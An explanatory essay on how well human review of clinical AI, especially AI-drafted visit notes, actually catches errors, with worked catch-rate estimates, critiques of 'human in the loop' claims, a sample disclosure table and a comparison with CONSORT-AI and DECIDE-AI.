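To find the errors the reviewer missed, the hospital has to have a second checker compare a random sample of the notes she accepted unchanged with the recording or other evidence from the visit. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, 20 of the 970 accepted notes are wrong, and a sample of 300 would contain about 6 faulty ones. If she catches 30%, 35 of 985 are wrong, and the sample would contain about 11. The hospital can add the number of missed errors it estimates from the sample to the number the reviewer corrected to recover the true error rate of 5%.

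*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for detecting faulty labels when no clean labels exist. The method compares the training labels with the model's confident predictions and treats strong disagreement as a sign of error. This can help experts find suspicious cases and see whether those cases cluster in one group of patients. The method seems less suited to errors the model has already learned, because the model may then confidently predict the wrong label.

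The simplest precaution is to record where each label came from. *False Confidence* concludes that only the expert-labelled part of its dataset is safe for testing, so users need to know which part that is. Medical records need the same precaution, because AI-drafted text stays in them for years and may later become training data. Readers can't tell from a signed note whether the doctor wrote it, edited it or approved it unread, unless the software stores that information with it.

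### One person who runs a process and oversees it

A clinician may also have to take part in a process while supervising it. In a small rural practice, the only doctor may review every AI-drafted note, decide on treatment and be responsible for noticing if the software becomes less reliable.

Baum and Laux expect conflicts in this, though they don't see it as contradictory. Doing the work keeps her engaged and familiar with the system, which helps her oversee it, but it also takes away some of the distance she needs. If she reports that the drafts have been unsafe for a month, she also admits that she approved unsafe notes during that time. She may also want to keep a tool that gets her home on time.

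One of the two proposed remedies is to divide oversight into layers. The doctor watches individual cases, a second person looks for patterns across many cases, and a third checks that the practice follows legal and internal rules. For the rural doctor, a regional health service could provide the other two layers, but its team must collect some evidence of its own. If the team only counts how often doctors edit the drafts, it will think the software works best where doctors are least attentive and so make the fewest edits.

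The other remedy is software that shows her when her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. Suppose she has approved 970 notes, 20 of them faulty, and a second program compares them with the recordings. If it flags half of the faulty notes and 2% of the sound ones, she can correct up to 10 errors by rechecking 29 notes, which would be a good use of her time. If the second program is built on the same model as the first, it may miss many of the same errors and flag only 2 of the 20 faulty notes. She would then recheck 21 notes to correct 2 errors.

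Baum and Laux acknowledge that neither remedy removes the tension. The layers have an advantage because they don't depend on the doctor's willingness to doubt herself.

### The critics of the label

Wilson and colleagues, who use the term "humanwashing", argue that the law has rewarded vague claims about human involvement. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a part, which gave companies a reason to mention a human without explaining what that person did. The GDPR's protections against solely automated decisions create a similar incentive, since a patient may lose them if a human takes part in the decision.

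They suggest asking two questions about any claim that a human is in the loop. Is the human involved while the system is learning, or when it is used to make decisions? If the latter, what effect does the human have, and what is the evidence? They regard a human with no evident effect as a probable case of humanwashing. This test is useful for reading a sales brochure, but it could be unfair to a careful supervisor of a reliable system, who rarely has reason to intervene. A hospital can get evidence of her effect by planting errors and checking whether she catches them.

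Abulibdeh and colleagues criticise human oversight more broadly in the *Lancet* viewpoint that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises for HIFA, a global health information network. They call it "symbolic reassurance" and give three reasons why it fails. AI can spread existing inequities on an unprecedented scale. Clinicians work under constraints that keep them from questioning the AI's output. A single reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, can't see harms that fall on people with a particular combination of disadvantages.

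The last reason is partly statistical. Suppose an AI misses 5% of cases of a disease overall, but 15% among older women who don't speak the local language well. A doctor who treats 20 such women with the disease in a year can expect 3 misses instead of 1, a difference she could easily attribute to chance. Across 50 such doctors, there would be 150 misses among 1,000 women instead of 50. An audit that recorded age, sex and language would find the pattern, and checking individual outputs, however carefully, could not replace that audit.

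Abulibdeh and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that everyone who contributes to a structural injustice shares responsibility for changing it. They propose that clinicians reason together with the AI as one voice among several, that communities govern these systems and have the authority to suspend harmful ones, and that the organisations that design and deploy the tools carry more of the liability.

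Van de Sande and colleagues, whose commentary Duke Health summarises, are less hostile to human review. They want hospitals to build their four conditions (knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene) into every stage, from buying a system to retiring it, so that safety doesn't depend on one clinician's vigilance. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the clinician must be able to inspect the underlying clinical information and to keep working safely when the system is unavailable.

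### Which proposals could work

Authority is the easiest of the four conditions to provide, since a hospital can grant it in a policy. The ability to intervene mostly requires software features, such as a button that lets a radiologist edit a report.

In roundtables with 121 clinicians and 35 ethicists and engineers, van Voorst found in *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* that oversight gets worse when clinicians lack digital literacy. Training takes time and would help, but it isn't enough on its own, because physicians trained in AI have still followed faulty advice in experiments.

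Time is the hardest condition to meet. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day and spends three minutes checking each note properly, the checking takes an hour. If the hospital bought the software to save her an hour, it has to choose between saving that time and having her check the notes. To ration the time, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that staff might only audit administrative tasks afterwards, while diagnoses and treatments need stronger controls beforehand. This seems right, though an AI-drafted note doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it can resemble paperwork and still affect the next operation if a drug is missing from it.

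Reasoning together with the AI takes still more time. It could work in a weekly meeting where specialists already discuss difficult cancers, because they can add the AI's opinion to the others, but not for every note or routine X-ray. Even in a meeting, someone would have to make sure the specialists gave their own views before they heard the AI's.

Community governance isn't limited by the shortage of clinicians' time, since a board that meets once a month doesn't have to look at each output. It could decide whether an AI that works badly for one group should stay in use. It would need audit results for that group, independent technical advice and a real power to suspend the system. It would also have to weigh the harm of suspending a tool that helps most patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues' proposal therefore complements checks on individual outputs, because a board that meets monthly can't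 stop a wrong dose before a patient receives it.

Making hospitals liable for some errors requires legislation or new contracts. The main reason to do it is that the hospital decides how many notes a doctor must review in an hour, and it would then pay for some of the resulting errors. A hospital might respond by improving the review process. It might also require more signatures to show that it had tried, unless courts asked what the signatures achieved.

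All of these proposals are harder to apply in poorer countries. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that where clinicians have very large numbers of patients, oversight that assumes a human is always available is unrealistic and may increase risk. In an interview study, *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, participants considered a human in the loop essential, partly because developers often train models on data from richer countries. Both views can be right, because a clinic may badly need someone who can recognise that a model doesn't suit its patients but have nobody with the time to check every result. Local experts could then do more good by testing the model before the clinic adopts it and auditing a sample of its results afterwards.

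### When an imperfect check is worth having

Evidence that reviewers miss many errors does not show that patients would be better off without reviewers. If 50 of 1,000 notes contain an error, a reviewer who catches only 30% of them still corrects 15 notes. At one minute per note, she spends about 67 minutes for each note she corrects, or about 33 minutes if she catches 60%. That much time would be well worth spending to correct a missing blood thinner, but not a spelling mistake.

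Review may also work better for notes than for diagnoses. Wilson and colleagues cite the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combining humans and AI led to gains in creating content and losses in making decisions. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* observes that studies in which AI beats physicians isolate complex reasoning, as licensing examinations do, and don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. A doctor who checks a note was in the room with the patient, so she has information that the AI may lack, even if it reasons better than she does.

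A human reviewer makes things worse if she introduces more errors than she removes. Even a helpful check can do harm if people use it to justify a system they would otherwise have rejected. Wilson and colleagues quote the researcher Ben Green, who argues that policies requiring human oversight let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

Suppose doctors make significant errors in 3% of the notes they write themselves. A hospital would reject an AI that made such errors in 5% of its notes, but it buys the AI because the vendor points out that a doctor will review every draft. If the doctor catches 30% of the errors and introduces none, 3.5% of the notes will still be wrong. Her review reduces the AI's errors, but more notes are wrong than before the hospital bought it. If she catches 60%, 2% will be wrong, and the purchase makes sense on this measure.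 The hospital can't know which is the case until it measures how many errors she catches.

### A description to publish in place of the label

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that institutions should specify who reviews AI-mediated decisions and when, what information and how much room for independent judgement the reviewers have, what they may override or reverse, and how they document the review. It also argues that patients should be able to find out who is answerable, ask for a human to reconsider a decision, and obtain a correction. These requirements cover most of what a useful description of the human's role needs, but they leave out how much time the reviewer gets and a measurement of how well she performs.

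An imaginary clinic that uses AI-drafted visit notes might publish the following:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who is the human? | The doctor who saw the patient |
| When does she act, and what if she does nothing? | After the visit; the draft stays out of the record until she signs it |
| What does she see? | The draft, the current drug list and, for seven days, the recording with a transcript |
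| What can she change? | Any part of the note; she can also discard it and write her own. She can't change the AI's settings |
| How much time does she have? | The schedule allows two minutes per note; the median doctor uses 50 seconds |
| How many errors do reviewers catch? | In a simulation, 33 of 60 planted errors (55%): 24 of 30 false statements and 9 of 30 omissions |
| How many correct notes do they spoil? | 2 of 200 in the same simulation (1%) |
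| What happens to her edits? | The developer may use them for training only after a second clinician has checked the note against the recording |
| Who supervises the system? | A records team checks 100 signed notes a month against the recordings and can suspend the software |

The table gives readers information that the phrase "human in the loop" leaves out. A patient can see from it that the doctors catch most false statements but miss most omissions. The clinic could then ask patients to read their notes, since patients were in the room and may notice what is missing. A hospital considering the same software can see that doctors use less than half of the time they have, so giving them more time may not help.

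A clinic could make its error checking look better than it is by planting obvious errors, so it should state who wrote them and how closely they resemble the AI's real ones. Small practices couldn't afford such a study, but the vendor could run one across many practices and publish the results. A practice that has measured nothing can write "not measured", which is still more informative than "human in the loop".

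### What reporting guidelines already ask

Researchers already have checklists for publishing studies of clinical AI. Poursoltan and colleagues describe DECIDE-AI as a guideline for early clinical evaluation and usability, and CONSORT-AI as one for randomised trials. Both are written mainly for predictive AI.

CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard checklist for trial reports, requires researchers to state the AI's intended use and users, the version they tested, what the system produces and how its output contributed to decisions. They must also report whether people handled the input data, what expertise this required, and any analysis of the system's errors. A compliant report should let readers tell whether the AI advised a doctor or acted alone, so that they don't take a trial of one role as evidence for another.

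DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers the human's work in more detail. Under it, researchers describe how they chose and trained the users, how the users saw the output, when they used it, and who made the final decision and how. They also report how often users agreed with the AI, why they did not follow it when they disagreed, and what errors occurred. This covers most of the clinic's answers about who acts, when, and what they see.

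Neither guideline specifically requires a catch rate for known errors or the time allowed for each case. The agreement rate can't replace the catch rate. In the example with a 5% error rate, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors agrees with the AI on 97% of the notes, and one who catches 30% agrees on 98.5%. A paper that reported only agreement would therefore make the system with the less careful reviewer look better. Researchers who already follow DECIDE-AI would need to add the time per case, the share of planted errors caught and the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changed.

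Hospitals have less guidance, because the checklists apply to published studies. Poursoltan and colleagues note that the checklists don't specify how to produce evidence from routine use, where most patients will encounter these systems.
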